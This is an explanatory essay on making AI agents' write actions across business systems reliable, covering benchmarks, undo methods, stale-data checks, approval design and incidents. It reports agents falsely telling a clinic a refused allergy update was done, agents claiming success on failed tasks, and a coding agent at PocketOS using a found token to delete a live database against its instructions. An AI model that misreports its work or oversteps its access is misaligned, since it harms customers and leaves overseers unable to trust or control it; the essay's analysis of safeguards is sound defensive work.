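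| Whether the customer has received the refund | The payment application | The ticket, a note in Salesforce |
| Whether someone still works at the company | Deel | Slack, a user's request |

An agent can't reliably work out this list from the data. If it uses the newest source or goes with the majority, it will rely on the Slack messages. Preferring databases to documents doesn't always work either. In Google's simulated coffee shop, only a memo explained why some sales had a price of zero.

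In another of the benchmark's tasks, a Slack message and an internal note announce that the company now shares its risk score with customers, and the correct reply gives the customer the score. Slack is therefore an acceptable source for a change of policy, even though it is a bad one for a ticket's status. But an attacker could have posted the same announcement, so an agent could reasonably keep the score confidential until a manager confirmed the change. A list of authorities should therefore also include who may change each rule.

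When sources conflict, Sadon and colleagues recommend following the authoritative record and telling the user about the conflict. That is enough for a status report, but before a write action the agent should stop and ask, because the authoritative record can also be out of date. For example, a colleague may have taken an angry call from the customer and forgotten to reopen the ticket.

Write actions can also make an error in one system look like evidence in another. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that never verified a flight booking but created two Google Calendar events with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", then told the user the booking was complete. Another agent that later checks the calendar will find what looks like independent confirmation.

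### A clinic told that a refused update was done

In one task, set at a healthcare company, a patient's record lists the wrong allergy. The user asks the agent to correct the entry and tell the clinic it has been corrected, but the gateway refuses the change. In 10 of 57 runs (18%), the model told the clinic that the company had updated the record. At a real clinic, a doctor might then prescribe from a record that still had the wrong allergy.

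The number of false messages sent may be higher, because a model can send the update and the message in the same turn, before the system reports that the update failed. Sadon and colleagues don't count this as a false claim. That is a fair way to assess the model, but the clinic would still receive the same message.

These results seem to conflict with *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026). Agents in that study invented a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply made the failure explicit, and agents that received a plain error reported it honestly. Era's gateway also returned a plain error in most tasks. The results probably differ because Era's user had asked in advance for a message announcing success, so a model could send it just by following the request literally. Neither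 study tested this explanation.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* also found that adding one sentence that named a failure state to the agent's instructions cut dishonest answers by a factor of about ten. For the allergy task, a user could ask the agent to tell the clinic whether the update worked, instead of telling the agent what to announce.

False reports of success are common in other tests too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents that explicitly signal when they have finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures.

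### What the 40% measures

The tasks were chosen to make it easy for the models to go wrong, and seven of them recreate failures that Sadon and colleagues had seen in earlier runs. The 40% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents go wrong in ordinary work.

Blocking every change also gives agents far more opportunities to make false claims than they would have in a real company. If 2% of a company's updates failed and an agent misreported 18% of those, about four in every 1,000 of its reports would be false. The blocking is partly due to how the product works. Eon states that its hosted systems reject writes, and that developers can't use them to test a product that has to write data back.

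The grading also has weaknesses. Only one person read the flagged runs, except for those the paper quotes, which a second person regraded. Nobody read the runs that the code didn't flag, so the count may miss unexpected kinds of violation. Sadon and colleagues also settled some grading rules after seeing initial results. Those rules reclassified 33 runs as violations and raised Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate from 17% to 22%. They applied the rules to every model and disclosed the effect, but that five-point increase is larger than the gap between the four best models.

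Sadon and colleagues may have an interest in Era, a product that helps companies test agents, and high failure rates would help promote it. They have not published the requests or the planted texts, because attackers could reuse them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tasks are fair. The large differences between models and between kinds of work are probably more dependable than the 40% figure, because every model faced the same tasks and rules.

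### When one update succeeds and the next fails

Because Era blocks every change, it can't test a job that stops halfway. In one task, the user asks the agent to raise a ticket's priority, add a note and post a notice in Slack, and all three steps fail. In a real company, the first might succeed and the second fail.

Within one database, a transaction prevents this. It groups several changes so that the database makes either all of them or none. Separate applications have no shared transaction. Suppose Birch has paid a $400 invoice twice, and a support manager asks an agent to refund one payment, close the Zendesk ticket and email Birch. The job can stop in several states:

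| Completed | Failed or not attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Ticket, email | Birch has the money, but a colleague who sees the open ticket may refund it again |
| Refund, ticket | Email | Birch has the money but doesn't know why |
| Ticket, email | Refund | Birch expects money that isn't coming, and no open ticket reminds anyone |

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent stops at the first failure, about 2% of three-step jobs end partly done (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.99² × 0.01). A company with 1,000 such refunds a month would have about 20 partly done refunds.

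The usual remedy is to undo the completed steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) uses a saga, an older database method that divides a long job into small transactions and pairs each with an operation that reverses it. If a step fails, software runs the reversing operations for the completed steps.

Closing the ticket is easy to undo, because software can reopen it. To undo the refund, the company would have to charge Birch again, and Birch's bank might decline. The email can't be undone. The company can only send a correction, and Birch may have acted on the email before it arrives. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts actions in advance by whether software can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for those it can't reverse at all. Few systems for agents offer any kind of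 undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and other state over time, found an undo feature in only 27.

Delaying the irreversible steps is usually better. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs reversible actions immediately, stores an undo step for each, and holds back emails and money transfers until the rest of the job has succeeded. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the hotel and the car and discards the email, though the customer may still owe the hotel a cancellation fee.

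One test of Atomix ran GPT-4.1 on simulated shop tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault in every tool call. With Atomix, the model completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving stray changes behind. With most other recovery methods, it completed at most two. It completed 16 with a method that restores a saved state and replays the work, but restoring an agent's memory can't unsend an email. In a separate test, Atomix held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. These results depend on developers having classified every action correctly.

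Birch's case has two irreversible steps, the refund and the email. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that no software sitting above the applications can guarantee that either both happen or neither does. If the refund goes out and the email fails, their software reports the unfinished job to an operator. The refund should go first, because a customer who receives the money without an explanation is easier to deal with than one who receives only the explanation.

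A step can succeed and still return an error. The payment application may send the $400 and lose its connection before it can reply. An agent that tries again would then pay Birch $800 in total. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes software that checks whether the action has taken effect and retries only if it hasn't. Some payment services also accept a unique reference, called an idempotency key, with each request and ignore a second request with the same key.

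### When a record changes between reading and acting

An agent can also act on information that has changed since the agent read it. Suppose it reads at 10:00 that Finance has approved Birch's refund, Finance withdraws the approval at 10:01, and the agent pays the refund at 10:02. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks from AgentDojo that need at least two tool calls, and judged that 56 of them had such a gap. Those are tasks in which a change could matter, whether or not anything did change. In the Slack tasks, the gap lasted 1.7 seconds on average, and combining the two calls into one tool cut it to 0.07 seconds. Few records change in such a short time. But requiring a manager's approval, which is meant to prevent bad actions, makes the problem worse because the gap can then last for hours. Software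 should check the facts again after the manager approves.

A second check shortly before the write still leaves a small gap. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) had another program change the record during that gap. Agents that checked and then wrote in a separate step made unsafe changes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as agents that didn't check. Five in eleven test situations, or 45.5%, included a harmful change, so the separate check caught none of them.

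The check has to be part of the write. A database can do both in one statement:

```sql
UPDATE refunds
SET status = 'paid'
WHERE refund_id = 812
  AND status = 'requested'
  AND approval = 'granted';
```

If Finance has withdrawn the approval, this statement changes nothing. If someone has only added a comment to the record, the write goes ahead. A simpler method gives every record a version number and refuses the write if the number has changed. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, both methods blocked the action after every harmful change they were designed to catch, but the version check also blocked it after 80% of the harmless changes. The condition check blocked it after none of the harmless changes, but somebody has to list the right conditions, and the check missed all five hazards that the researchers left off the list.

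The study also found that ordinary software, rather than the model, should store the version number. When the model supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes because some models gave a different number from the one they had received. The models in that part of the test were small, and stronger ones would probably copy the number more reliably, but there is little reason to depend on that.

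No single statement can check an approval in Jira and send money in a payment application. The company could instead have Finance release refunds in the payment application, so that the approval and the payment would be in the same system.

### Approvals that depend on earlier steps

Even an up-to-date check can miss a problem if it covers only the final action. For example, an agent can safely send a marketing draft with public prices to an outside platform, but sending the draft is a leak if the agent copied internal prices into it ten steps earlier.

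In *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) built 100 pairs of workflows like this. Both workflows in a pair end with the same action, but only one breaks a policy. A language model that saw only the last action, including its content, detected 9% of the violations. The same model detected 96% when it also received the earlier steps and worked out from them who had approved what, where the data came from and where it was going. It wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless versions.

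The 9% is low by design because Cong and colleagues kept only cases in which no single step reveals the violation. Their comparison of existing safeguards is more informative. A rule-based check that read all the earlier steps, but didn't work out what they implied, missed 92% of the violations. The best safeguard they tested, GuardAgent, missed 39%. Besides keeping a log, software therefore has to track the facts that determine whether the next step is allowed.

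Cong and colleagues also audited an online retailer's marketing agent over four weeks. Only 8% of its workflows ended in a visible policy violation, but they reported a residual risk of 0.61 because many of the proposed final steps, including some unsent drafts, would have broken a policy. Auditing each action took a median of 0.43 seconds and cost about a quarter of a cent, which seems cheap for checking a payment or a message to thousands of customers.

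Companies can also divide the work between agents with different roles, as they do with employees. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with EntCollabBench, which has 11 agents in six departments. Each agent can use only the tools its role needs and has to ask another agent for anything else. This limits the damage any one agent can do but adds handoffs. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the 300 tasks. On operational tasks with several stages, it completed 78% of the stages but only 50% of the tasks.

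Many failures happened at a handoff, for example when one agent asked another to publish an article but didn't give it the text. Others came at the end of a task, when an agent had to send an email or arrange a meeting. Failed searches were the most damaging to a company's data. When some agents couldn't find the incident or article they were supposed to update, often because they searched by the wrong identifier, they created a new one. The company then has two records of the same incident, and the next agent may find the wrong one.

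Three of the 11 agents decided whether to approve finance, legal and procurement requests. The best score was 80% on single requests and 40% on requests with several stages. An answer also had to cite the right rules, so some failures may have been correct decisions with a wrong citation. The models are older than the best ones in the Era test, but these scores are still far too low to let one model approve another model's payments.

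### The deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it came across a login that didn't match. It looked for another credential, found a token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The agent needed only one call to delete the volume, and the deletion took nine seconds.

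PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them, but no software enforced this. A review of approved connectors wouldn't have helped either, because the agent used a token it found on the computer.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup, but the payment service Stripe was still billing customers who had signed up since then and whose accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane spent a day helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails, and expected the mismatch with Stripe to take weeks to resolve. Restoring one system from an old backup can therefore leave it with data that doesn't match any of the systems that stayed current.

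In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company later recovered the data. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay for programs. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating one didn't make the choice obvious.

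The 48-hour delay is probably the most useful change, because it works even if the agent has too much access and nobody notices the request in time. It makes an irreversible action reversible, and other providers could do the same for most deletions.

### Approving before, reading back afterwards

A delay doesn't help with an email or a refund, so a company may want a person to approve such actions first. This works only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But in a controlled study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic replaced one routine prompt with a dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more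 earlier prompts. Anthropic's automatic check caught 89%. The company was promoting that check, and approving a refund differs from approving a line of code, but repetition probably makes people less careful with both.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files, so the users couldn't tell what they were approving.

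Companies should therefore ask for approval rarely, mainly for actions that nobody can undo, and show the approver what the action will do. For Birch's refund, the screen should show the amount, the recipient, Finance's approval in Jira and the text of the email. A manager who sees only a request to use the payment tool can't judge whether the refund is right.

Reading back the result addresses a different problem, that of agents reporting success when nothing happened. After each change, ordinary software fetches the record from the authoritative system and compares it with the intended result. In the allergy task, it would find the old allergy and block the message to the clinic. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that a second model also reduced invented results when it checked the agent's work against the tools' output. A second model that reads only the agent's account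 is less dependable, because *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that models judging such accounts took long, complex sequences of actions as evidence of success.

Reading back has limits. Some applications take a moment to show a change, so a check made too soon can find the old value. It can't recall an email, and if the agent intended to refund the wrong customer, the check will confirm that the wrong customer has the money. Birch's refund therefore needs both safeguards, in this order:

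1. The agent prepares the refund, the ticket update and the email, without changing anything.
2. A manager approves all three together.
3. Software confirms that Finance's approval still stands, then sends the refund with a unique reference.
4. Software looks up the refund in the payment application. If it isn't there, the job stops and the manager gets a warning.
5. Software closes the ticket, checks that it is closed, and sends the email.

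With 1,000 refunds a month, a manager would still have to approve about 50 every working day and would probably stop reading them closely. The company could let software pay small refunds automatically when the payment application shows two identical charges, and send only the rest to the manager.
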